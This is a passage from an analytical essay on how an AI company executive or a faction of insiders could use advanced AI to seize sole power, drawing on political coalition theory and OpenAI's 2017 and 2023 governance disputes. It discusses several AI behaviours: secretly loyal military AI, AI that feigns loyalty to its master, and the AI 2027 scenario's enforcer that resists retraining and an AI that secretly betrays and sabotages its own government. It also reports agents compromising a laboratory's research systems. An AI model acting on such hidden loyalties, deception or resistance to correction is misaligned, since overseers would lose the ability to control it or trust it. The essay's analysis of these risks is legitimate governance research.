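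The story depends on four assumptions: (1) AI systems end up with the goals their developers intend, (2) other people cannot reliably check what those goals are, (3) one company in one country has a commanding lead, and (4) the head of that company is hungry for power and takes the opportunity. Kastner admits that the first two are in tension, because it is hard to see how anyone could give an AI the right goals without being able to tell what its goals are. Many safety researchers also doubt the first. If giving AI the right goals proved so difficult that it required a slowdown under government supervision, the executive would have much less freedom to act alone.

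The team's guesses for the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI does not take over. Someone who put the chance of an AI takeover at 50% would halve these figures to get the overall risk. Including small groups as well as individuals would raise the probability. The tenfold range reflects how little anyone knows about this, and the detail of the story does not make it more likely. Kastner regards the scenario as one of several plausible routes.

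The committee is the least convincing part of the story. When Kastner posted *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on LessWrong, an internet forum, one reader doubted that subtle influence could achieve so much. The reader argued that many people compete for high office, and the losers would probably notice if something were badly wrong. An AI vastly better than any human at politics would probably succeed, the reader thought, but a merely superhuman one might not. Another reader pointed out that there is plenty of research on nudging large groups, but little evidence that AI could get a particular person to do a particular thing. This objection applies to the committee, whose members are individuals with their own ambitions and advisers.

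Kastner replied that the AI might need only the skill of the best human politicians if it also knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. The executive also starts out powerful and well known, which helps. This answer is reasonable if everybody relies on the same AI, but much weaker if the committee's members can take advice from another one.

### Whom the leader would still need

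In the scenario, AI replaces the engineers before it replaces anyone who could use force. This order is plausible because research happens largely on computers, while guarding a building does not. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run. That could fall below $1, but robots would have to improve greatly to match people at every physical task. For some time, a leader might no longer need researchers but still depend on electricians, guards and the people who make chips.

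The armed forces would be harder to take over than a laboratory. Davidson told AXRP that the best general-purpose AI would probably not control weapons directly. Hundreds of specialised systems would run different kinds of equipment, and contractors and officers would check the designs. Armed forces already worry about Chinese attempts to take control of their systems, so they would be looking for hidden weaknesses. Davidson thinks it might be impossible for one company to keep control of all these systems, and that the company might not know until it tried.

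But a leader may not need full control. Davidson thinks it would be enough if 10% of the armed forces' AI systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Many of the people whose support looks essential only have to stand aside, and the incentive to free-ride gives them a reason to. The leader also needs the country to keep functioning afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because of widespread discontent. With enough AI workers, a similar government might stay in power despite such discontent.

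Legal authority is harder to automate. An AI can recommend an order, but in most institutions a particular official has to sign it. This gives presidents an advantage over company heads. A president can argue publicly, at little risk, that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. A company head has access to the AI from the start but must keep its loyalty to them secret, perhaps for years, because someone could invent a better test and run it on an old model. A president would have to intervene heavily in the company to get exclusive access. Davidson sees arguments both ways about which is more likely to succeed.

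An executive and a president who worked together would have most of what they needed to seize power, but each would have to wonder when the other might stop needing a partner. In an established autocracy such as China or Russia, the head of state has already taken many of the steps toward concentrating power, and Davidson considers the danger there especially high.

### Rivals with the same idea

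In Svolik's model, one leader tries to grab power while a coalition watches, but in a winning laboratory or state several people could try. Davidson suggests that the staff who give a model its final character might be better placed than anyone to make it secretly loyal. The head of security, a cabinet minister or the owner of the data centres might also have opportunities. If two of them tried at once, they might expose each other, or each might end up with an AI that controlled only part of the system.

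Egorov and Sonin point out that many undemocratic regimes are balances between factions that cannot defeat one another, rather than rule by one person. An AI project could settle into a similar balance if each faction had comparable systems. Davidson concedes that if armed forces bought AI from two companies, the head of either company would find it harder to take them over.

But equal ability would not always produce equal power. Someone decides which AI goes into the state's weapons and offices, and other people can't install their own. A minister with an excellent AI adviser still has no access to the army's robots. A small lead may also be enough if the leader can use it to shut competitors down, as OpenBrain does with the president's help. Having several ambitious insiders could shorten the struggle instead of preventing it, because anyone who thinks a colleague is about to take control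 has a reason to try first, even if they would have been content to share.

### Whether the AI would obey its new master

The executive also has to trust the AI. Kastner points out that a takeover by an executive with a loyal AI and a takeover by an AI that is using the executive look "basically identical from the outside". *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that someone could seize power with an AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and might rule until the AI took over. A leader who had replaced every human supporter with AI would have nobody left to help.

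Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, hoped executives would be put off by the risk that an AI able to deceive everyone else for its master's benefit may also be able to deceive its master. Davidson was not convinced. He argued that an AI that has learned to pass other people's tests might still fail tests that only the company knows about, and that an AI able to deceive its master doesn't necessarily intend to. In his view, an executive who was already willing to sell the AI to everyone must have decided that it was safe enough. But he accepted that a plotter would want to spread the AI faster and further than a cautious company would, which makes any mistake about the AI's loyalty more harmful.

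Filan suggested that even a one-in-20 chance of disaster should worry people whose lives are already comfortable, but that depends on how much they want power. Suppose an executive values the present situation at 1, sole rule at X and disaster at 0. A 5% risk is worth taking if 0.95X is more than 1, so X only has to be about 1.05. This assumes the executive doesn't care about the rest of humanity; someone who did would put disaster far below 0. Exposure is a better deterrent, because if half of all plots were discovered before they could succeed, with equally ruinous results for the plotter, X would have to be at least 2.1.

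These figures assume that an executive who does nothing is safe. If there is a 40% chance that a rival will ruin the executive first, doing nothing is worth only 0.6, and the gamble makes sense once X exceeds about 1.3. Fear of one another could lead insiders to trust an AI they would otherwise think too dangerous to use.

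## The case that the winners can share power

Fear can also stop insiders from attacking one another. Anyone who helps expel a colleague could be expelled next, and may decide it is safer to keep the colleague. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin built a theory of ruling groups on this idea in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), and published it in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. This fear is probably the best reason to think that the winners of an AI race could share power without trusting one another.

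Each member of a ruling group has some power, which might be troops in a junta, or computing power, access rights and guards in an AI project. Members who together hold more than half of the power can expel the others, who lose everything and never return. The remaining members divide the benefits of rule in proportion to their power, so everyone would like to belong to a small group. Nobody can make a binding promise. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup able to expel the others would itself be safe afterwards.

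### Why three people can hold together

Suppose four people run the project and their power is 3, 4, 5 and 6. The total is 18, so any three of them can expel the fourth.

Two people with unequal power can never hold together, because the stronger one has more than half and can expel the other. This is what protects a group of three. If the 4 and the 5 expelled the 3, the 5 would then have a majority of the remaining 9 and could expel the 4. The 4 can foresee this and refuses to take part. Any other pair would leave its weaker partner exposed in the same way. Three people are therefore safe as long as none of them outweighs the other two, and that is true of any three of these four. The members' shares show which three will act together:

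| Coalition | Share of the 3 | Share of the 4 | Share of the 5 | Share of the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 17% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 25% | 33% | 42% | – |
| 3, 4 and 6 | 23% | 31% | – | 46% |
| 3, 5 and 6 | 21% | – | 36% | 43% |
| 4, 5 and 6 | – | 27% | 33% | 40% |

The members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 each do best in the coalition that excludes the member with a strength of 6, so they expel that member and then stay together.

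If the strongest member has 13 instead of 6, the result is reversed. The other three have only 12 between them, so the strongest member expels them all and rules alone. At any level below 12, the others can still expel the strongest member. In the theory, going from 11 to 13 therefore takes the strongest member from being about to lose everything to ruling alone.

Joint rule can therefore last only while no member's hold on the AI outweighs the combined hold of the others. Expelling the member with power 6 also lowers this threshold. That member would have needed more than 12 to rule alone, but in the remaining group of three, the member with power 5 needs only more than 7. If that member's power grew by 10% a month while the others' stayed the same, it would pass 7 in the fourth month. If everyone's power grew at the same rate, however fast, the balance between them would not change.

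The theory also assumes that an expelled member's power disappears, but that member's data centres would still exist. If the 5 took over everything the 6 had controlled, the 5 would have 11 against the other two members' combined 7 and could rule alone. If the three remaining members divided it equally, they would have 5, 6 and 7 and could still share power. They would want to agree on the division before the expulsion, but nothing would bind the 5 to the agreement.

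Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas or councils of three should be more common than those of two. By their reasoning, if members have nearly equal power, groups of three, seven and fifteen are stable and the sizes in between are not. Twelve such people running a secret project would not last as a group, because seven of them could expel the other five. The seven would then be safe from further expulsions, because three of them would not be a majority, and a group of four, five or six would itself be unstable.

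But if one of the seven died, three of the remaining six could have just over half of the power and expel the rest. If one of those three then died, the stronger survivor would rule alone. Real groups are probably more stable, since people rarely know exactly how much power their colleagues have, and many would rather not turn on them. Still, joint rule that depends only on a balance of strength could collapse if a single member died.

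Making expulsion harder doesn't necessarily make members safer. Suppose the group whose members have 3, 4 and 5 units of power changes its rules so that an expulsion needs more than 60% of the power. The members with 4 and 5 units have 75% between them, so they can still expel the member with 3. The member with 5 would then have only 56% of the remaining power, too little to expel the member with 4. The member with 4 therefore no longer has that reason to protect the member with 3. To keep all three safe, the rule would have to require more than 75%.

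### What meetings and parties add

The four people in the example know how strong each of them is. Members of a real project would have to find this out, and Boix and Svolik explain how regular meetings help. In their model of a dictatorship, there is something to divide in good times and nothing in a crisis, but only the leader knows which it is. Allies who receive nothing can't tell a crisis from theft. They have to threaten a revolt in either case, so even an honest leader may lose power in a crisis. If the allies meet in a council that can inspect the accounts, they need to threaten a revolt only when the leader has cheated. The equivalent in an AI project would be to let colleagues test the newest model themselves.

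The leader keeps the bargain only if future benefits matter enough to outweigh what cheating would bring now. Suppose that the allies should receive half of the benefits and that times are good 60% of the time. Boix and Svolik's formulas then give these minimum values for the leader's discount factor:

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Minimum without meetings | Minimum with meetings |
|---|---|---|
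| 50% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.94 |

A leader with a discount factor of 0.85 would share power if there were meetings and a revolt had an even chance of success. Without meetings, the same leader would cheat. If a revolt had only a 10% chance of success, the leader would cheat with or without meetings. As AI takes over the work of soldiers and engineers, a revolt's chance of success could fall that far even while the project's council kept meeting.

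Until the purges of 1936 to 1938, the Soviet Politburo, the committee at the top of the Communist Party, decided the main questions together and generally followed its own rules. By then, Stalin was too strong for the others to remove. The rules stayed essentially the same, but Stalin and a handful of favourites made the decisions, often late at night and without any record. When Stalin's health declined and he was often away from Moscow, his deputies began to meet regularly without him, 39 times in 1950 and 42 times in 1952. They set up committees with fixed members and agendas, which the party's leaders built on after his death. Boix and Svolik reasonably conclude that the balance of power shaped the institution more than the other way round.

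Meetings can reveal a broken promise, but they don't give anyone a reason to make a good promise. In Magaloni's *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008), a rival can either build up a conspiracy or stay loyal, and both choices turn out badly. A leader has no need to reward a loyal, harmless rival. Paying a dangerous one doesn't work because the rival can take the money and rebel anyway.

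Suppose supreme office is worth 100, a plot would have a 40% chance of success, and the rival would lose 15 by attempting it. Plotting is then worth 25, so a rival who expects nothing for staying loyal will plot. Magaloni's solution is for the leader to give up control over appointments and let a political party make them. If the party offers a 50% chance of a career worth 60, loyalty is worth 30 and the rival stays loyal. But if the rival thinks the party has only a 50% chance of surviving, loyalty is worth 15 and the rival plots. The solution therefore works only if the party really controls who gets office and its members expect it to last.

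Magaloni compared autocracies between 1950 and 2000 and found that those run by parties were more stable than military ones. Mexico had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence. After its rulers founded a national party in 1929, it had regular, peaceful successions every six years, according to Boix and Svolik. Parties may be more likely to form where rulers are already fairly secure, so they may not explain all of the stability.

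An AI project could copy the arrangement by letting a lasting body decide who holds its senior posts, and Anthropic's trust already does a little of this. However, a promised career is worth little to people who expect AI to replace them. To keep rivals loyal, the posts would have to give their holders a share of command, such as a key needed to deploy any new model.

Bringing rivals into the government makes them less likely to rebel from outside but puts them in a better position to stage a coup, a problem the political scientist Jack Paine examined in *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma* (2021). A post is valuable to a rival because the leader can't easily take it back, which also makes it a good base for an attack. Meng, Paine and Powell's (2023) review of research on power-sharing in autocracies covers institutions including courts, cabinet positions and the army. Some of these give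 a rival more power against the leader than others. Command of the army is more dangerous than a seat on a court, for example, because a general can arrest a leader rather than just obstruct one.

The same distinction would be useful in an AI project. A member with a full copy of the model weights and a data centre could use the AI against the others, while a member whose key only blocks deployment could not. Keyholders who share control of one system are therefore less able to attack each other than members who each have their own. But sharing control also makes deadlock more likely, and a keyholder could demand favours in return for cooperating.

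### An AI that enforces the bargain

All these arrangements rely on members who are willing and able to punish cheating, but an AI might enforce the terms for them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could keep an institution faithful to its original goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die and successors reinterpret the rules, whereas software can be copied exactly and many copies can check one another for errors. The goals could be a compromise between several parties. The institution would still need enough power to defend itself, which it could get if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

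*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes how two parties who do not trust each other at all might build such an enforcer. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty in July 2028 and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 keeps enforcing the treaty even if someone later orders it to do otherwise or tries to retrain it. The two countries then replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1.

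Replacing the chips is the most dangerous stage, because a country that finished first would be at the mercy of the other. Both sides therefore replace their chips gradually and at about the same speed, starting with the most important, so that neither would gain by backing out. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips on both sides comply with the treaty, anyone who wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war at home.

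The factions of a single laboratory or state could do the same on a smaller scale. They would agree on who may use the AI and for what, train an enforcer on these terms and hand over their systems in stages. If this worked, a group of seven would no longer break up when one member died of a heart attack, because the enforcer would protect the six survivors from one another. In the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, the enforcer would be the member with 13 units of power. It would have to be stronger than everyone else combined, and the members would be safe only as long as its instructions were right.

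If an AI enforces the agreement between factions, a great deal depends on who trains it. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leaders think they have signed a peace treaty, but their own AI has betrayed them by negotiating a secret second agreement about who gets the resources of space. The mechanism that enforces the public treaty also enforces the secret one. Around 2030, AI systems sabotage the Chinese government's attempt to suppress protests, and the government falls. This story departs from the assumption that the AI obeys some human, but a human faction could add secret terms in the same way if it alone supplied the engineers who trained the enforcer. The other factions would need their own experts, and preferably their own AI, to check the work. Even that might not convince them. *AI 2027* points out that China would not trust an American lie detector, and that someone might have sabotaged a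 Chinese one.

The power to amend the terms is just as important. If nobody can amend them, the members are stuck with their mistakes and with rules written for other circumstances. If every member must agree, each can hold out for a better deal. If a majority can amend them, the 3, the 4 and the 5 can remove the 6 from the agreement, and the enforcer will help them do it. A sensible compromise might protect each member's basic share from amendment and leave the rest to a majority. People would still disagree about what counts as basic, and whoever interprets the terms would have some of the power the members thought they had given up.

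An enforcer would also be dangerous if only some of the members controlled it. The group of 3, 4 and 5 holds together because the 4 can't trust the 5 to keep a promise. If an AI could guarantee that promise, they could expel the 3 and share power safely. The technology that could make a general agreement permanent would therefore also remove the main protection of anyone left out of a smaller one, so the members would have to reach the general agreement before any of them could make a private one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives another reason to start early: agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes extremely fast.

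### Independent access as a safeguard

The winners might share power for their own benefit, but three people who divide the world among themselves and make their rule permanent may be little better for everyone else than a single permanent ruler. Some writers instead recommend sharing power so that nobody can entrench themselves. They would keep several bodies strong enough that none can rule alone.

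*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under a verified agreement, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

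Inside one country, the equivalent would be to give the executive, the legislature and the courts, or a company's management and its board, independent access to AI of similar ability. Each body would need its own machines, its own staff to maintain them, and at least one way of checking the AI that did not rely on the others. A committee seat would not be enough if another member supplied the committee's AI or could cut off its computing power. This arrangement would be expensive, and each additional copy of the weights would create another opportunity for theft or misuse.

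One objection is that such a balance invites someone to strike first. Each body knows that a rival could become dominant and would then no longer have a reason to share. Magaloni's model supports this worry, since in it rivals strong enough to win do better by seizing power than by accepting a concession. States could behave the same way. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* warns that very rapid AI progress could lead them to race to sabotage one another and to deploy powerful systems for strategic advantage.

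Suppose that several bodies have equal shares of command, and one of them considers a surprise attack. It gets everything if it defeats all the others and loses everything if it fails, and its chances against each are equal and independent. With three bodies, a peaceful share is worth a third, so the attack makes sense only if the chance of defeating both rivals is above 33%, which requires a chance of at least 58% against each. With five bodies, a share is worth only a fifth, but the attacker has to defeat four rivals and needs a chance of at least 67% against each, so adding bodies makes an attack less attractive.

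If the bodies sharing power all use the same AI or the same security software, one flaw may defeat them all. With five bodies, one of them then needs only a 20% chance of success to make attacking the others worthwhile, and adding bodies lowers that threshold. Five ministries with accounts on one company's model would be a much more tempting target than three ministries with their own systems.

A body that fears attack may accept lower odds when deciding whether to attack first. If one of three bodies thinks there is an even chance that a rival will attack successfully, the value of waiting falls from a third to a sixth. It may then attack with only a 41% chance of defeating each rival, if those chances are independent. Its rivals can make the same calculation, and their preparations for defence may look like preparations for an attack.

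Defenders of power-sharing can reply that the danger comes from the advantage of striking first, which the members can reduce. They can keep their systems in separate places, so that the victims of a surprise attack could still hit back. They can upgrade at the same pace, as the two countries in *AI 2027* do with their chips, so that nobody has a few months of superiority to exploit. They can also let inspectors into one another's facilities. AI Frontiers proposes inspecting whole laboratories to enforce limits on AI development, and inspectors who saw everything might also notice preparations for an attack. These measures can work even if the members still want more power, as long as they make an attack less attractive than a secure share.

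This reply is convincing if progress is slow enough for inspectors to keep up and the bodies start out about equally strong. It is much weaker if one improvement made over a weekend could take somebody from 11 to 13. Giving everyone access would also come too late if one member already had a large lead, because that member would see the plan as a reason to act before the others caught up. But concentrating access doesn't remove the temptation to attack, since whoever has most of it is much more likely to succeed. For those who want to prevent one-person rule, an imperfect balance is still the better risk, provided they establish it early and don't build all of it on the same system.

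## Can staff and investors still overrule the people in charge?

OpenAI has had two open fights over who should control its technology. Its founders fell out over the question in 2017, and in 2023 its board fired the chief executive and then took him back. Nobody had a decisive lead in AI either time, so the losers could start again elsewhere, and several did. Even so, these fights are the best evidence on whether the head of an AI project needs the support of its staff and investors.

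### The founders' dispute

In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with about 55 employees. Elon Musk, one of its founders, supplied much of the money and co-chaired the board with Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever led the research and Greg Brockman led the engineering. OpenAI published many of their emails while Musk was suing the company (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI chose emails that helped its case, and the founders' calls and meetings are mostly missing, but the emails show what leverage each founder thought they had.

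That July, Sutskever estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, and called funding the biggest thing outside the founders' direct control. A non-profit was unlikely to raise that much, so the founders agreed to set up a company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and own 50% to 60% of it.

Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote that this would give him control at first, but not for long, because the board would grow to 12 or 16 people. At 16, his four seats would carry only 25% of the votes. However, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block an addition, so Musk's four appointees could keep the board at seven and preserve his majority.

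On 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He warned that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but the negotiation had convinced them otherwise. All of them feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and Sutskever saw no sense in building a company that would let Musk create one. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also reported that the email questioned Altman's motives for wanting to be chief executive.

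Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, writing that once the company was really on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control because they expected their shares to be valuable within two or three years. This private benefit kept them quiet for a time, as selectorate theory would predict.

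Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. According to OpenAI, he then proposed merging it into Tesla, his car company, but the staff did not want to work there. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and in December told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". They set up a company under the non-profit's control in March 2019, and Microsoft became its main backer.

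Musk could stop paying, but he couldn't make the researchers build AGI for him. They could refuse his terms, but refusing would have achieved little without another source of money. Funders lose their veto once someone else agrees to pay, as do researchers if the laboratory can replace them. Sutskever and Brockman predicted that threats to leave would become less effective as AGI came closer, and their prediction had its first serious test six years later.

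### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023, OpenAI had about 770 employees and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it, according to PYMNTS. The non-profit's board still governed the company, and Microsoft had no seat on it. Employees were looking forward to selling their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, remove him from the board and remove Brockman as chairman. The four were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the smallest possible majority. Altman and Brockman took no part. OpenAI (2023) said in its public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman was supposed to stay and report to her. He quit the same day, as did three others, including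 Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, as SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported.

Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale, which had been in its final stages, was now in doubt. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, campaigned for him and Brockman to return. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Around midnight, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit.

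On Monday 20 November, most of the staff signed a letter to the board. According to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the signers demanded that every director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, they said, they might join the two men at Microsoft, which had assured them of a job for every OpenAI employee. They also alleged that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Shear promised to investigate how the dismissal came about.

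Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and also signed the letter, which had more than 500 signatures by then (Fortune, 2023). If he had changed his mind before Friday, there would have been no majority for the dismissal. By Monday his vote no longer mattered, because Altman and Brockman had left the board and the other three directors outnumbered him.

By Tuesday 21 November, at least 725 of the about 770 employees (94%) had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Late that night the two sides reached a settlement. Altman returned as chief executive, and Brockman returned with him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor, a technology executive whom the signers had suggested, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board.

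The staff did not get everything they asked for. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his board seat, while Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain theirs. The new board also promised an independent review. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer, which OpenAI announced the following week. The share sale went ahead. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more.

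The law firm WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for the review. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but has not released the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had hurried, given important stakeholders no notice and not let Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Altman then rejoined the board. Taylor and Summers, who had commissioned the review, owed their board seats to the settlement.

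### Whom OpenAI could not do without

The board kept its legal powers throughout, including the power to dismiss chief executives, and by Sunday it had appointed its second replacement. But it could not run the company with only the 45 or so employees who had not signed the letter.

Altman's work was less essential than his return might suggest. He told staff in a message that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". The company did need its staff, and they had made their work conditional on his return. In selectorate theory, challengers cannot make a binding promise of a place to their supporters, but Microsoft came close by offering a place to everyone. The number of signatures was also public and rising by the hour, so the signers avoided the usual problem of each person waiting for someone else to take the risk.

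Microsoft had no vote against the board. Its influence came from being able to hire the whole company, which very few firms could have afforded, and to supply the computing power staff needed to continue their work. When Musk threatened to stop funding in 2017, the researchers were still free to look for money elsewhere. Microsoft gave staff somewhere to go, which let them use the threat of leaving against the board. Investors who couldn't make such an offer would probably have had to rely on persuasion.

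The explanation most flattering to Altman is that his staff were loyal to him. Voss (2023), an OpenAI employee, wrote that week of trusting the company's leaders and choosing "to continue building" with them. The four people who resigned on the Friday fit this explanation best, because they left before Microsoft had offered them anything and when they could have lost a great deal by leaving.

Money was an obvious motive for the other employees, as a reply to Voss's post pointed out. If current employees had sold the whole $1 billion of stock in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. But moving to Microsoft would have endangered the value of those shares unless Microsoft made up the loss, so employees had a financial reason to threaten to leave and to hope they would never have to. In the letter, the signers wrote cautiously that they "may choose to resign". Nobody knows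 how many would have left if the board had held out for another week, or how many signed because nearly all of their colleagues had.

The board also prepared badly. It lost its interim chief executive within two days, failed to warn the investor that could hire its staff, and gave employees one vague phrase to explain their leader's departure. This poor preparation seems to best explain why the board lost so fast, while loyalty and money explain why the staff were so ready to take the other side. With better preparation, the board might have kept enough senior people to survive the weekend, but it would still have needed most of the staff.

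WilmerHale found that the board's decision to dismiss Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Fortune cited anonymous sources who said that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit its harms. Those disagreements may have added to the distrust without being the reason for the vote. We can therefore infer little from the crisis about what staff would do if a board dismissed an executive over a specific danger and showed them the evidence.

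In 2023, the staff overruled the people legally in charge in favour of the person in charge in practice. An executive who wanted sole command could benefit from the same kind of loyalty. The staff's leverage would depend heavily on whether they had anywhere else to go. If one project had a decisive lead, no rival could offer comparable work, and a secret government project might forbid its staff to work for a rival at all. Without such an alternative, staff who resigned would give up any influence over the most important technology in the world.

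### Safety staff who protested or left

AI researchers have unusual influence because they are scarce. Brookings quotes a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. The best researchers can earn $5 million or more a year. But Brookings also says there may be no employee who can stop a release alone, because executives control the budgets and can replace anyone who resigns. Safety staff have less influence than researchers as a whole, because a company can keep improving its models for some time without them.

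The most consequential departure of OpenAI staff came in 2020 and 2021, when Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic. Some of them said they wanted to build AI that reflected different values on safety. OpenAI's leaders stayed in command but now had a serious competitor run by their former colleagues. Musk and Sutskever also started AI companies after losing their disputes at OpenAI.

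Factions at OpenAI could leave and found rival companies because its lead was small enough for newcomers to catch up. A faction with that option has less reason to keep fighting for control, so OpenAI's disputes may have been milder than a dispute inside a winning lab or state would be.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team computing power, but the pledge didn't give the team's leaders any machines they could refuse to hand back. The company formed the team in July 2023, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI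 also created a safety committee of the board that month, with Altman as one of its members.

Former employees won a concession at about the same time. Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, had refused. OpenAI dropped the demand and released former employees from the promise. This made it easier for insiders to warn the public, and perhaps each other, but it gave them no say over the models.

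In July 2026, employees of several laboratories issued a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It had 1,324 signatures in early August (Willison, 2026). The signers included Sutskever and Pachocki. Pachocki had resigned in protest in 2023 and was now OpenAI's chief scientist.

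The statement had more signatures than the 2023 letter but put much less pressure on employers. Its signers did not threaten to walk out, and they came from several companies, so no single employer risked losing nearly all its staff. Senior executives also signed, so it was not really a revolt against management. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, which is why the signers turned to Washington. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

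The statement put well-known insiders on record as willing to accept a slowdown. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, while OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. But the statement did not cause OpenAI's one pause that summer, a two-week suspension of some training of its newest models after its agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI had begun restricting that work on 20 July, eight days before the statement appeared.

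Public resignations followed in the autumn. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Stokel-Walker noted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (November 2026) that, under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates still made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to release.

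On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further and urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Mass departures could deprive the companies of scarce skills and make it harder for them to claim that responsible people were in charge. But they could also remove the people who might refuse an illegitimate order later.

The effect of resignations depends a good deal on whether people leave together. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 of them would refuse to help an executive seize sole command, and 250 refusals would be enough to stop the attempt. If 100 of the 300 resign over a year and the company replaces them with more obedient people, only 200 are left, which is too few. If all 300 leave in the same week, the work stops, at least until the company can replace them. Resigning separately may be the right choice for each person's conscience, but it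 can leave too few people inside to stop the executive.

Employees who leave also lose access to information, so they can describe the models they knew but not later ones. Safety staff who leave will have more influence if they take their knowledge to a regulator, a rival or a body with a vote than if they stop working.

### Would a walkout still stop a laboratory?

In November 2026, three years after the staff letter, OpenAI published new figures on how much of its research its AI agents could do. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing code. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) gives the success rates by task length, measured by the time a person would need. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the rates for two kinds of work.

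| Research tasks given to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |
| Checking on training runs | – | 79% |
| Complex code for running finished models | – | 25% |

The first two rows count only tasks that researchers chose to delegate and that agents finished without anyone stepping in. Researchers presumably keep much of the work they expect agents to fail at. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better choices about what to delegate, though this is unlikely to explain all of it.

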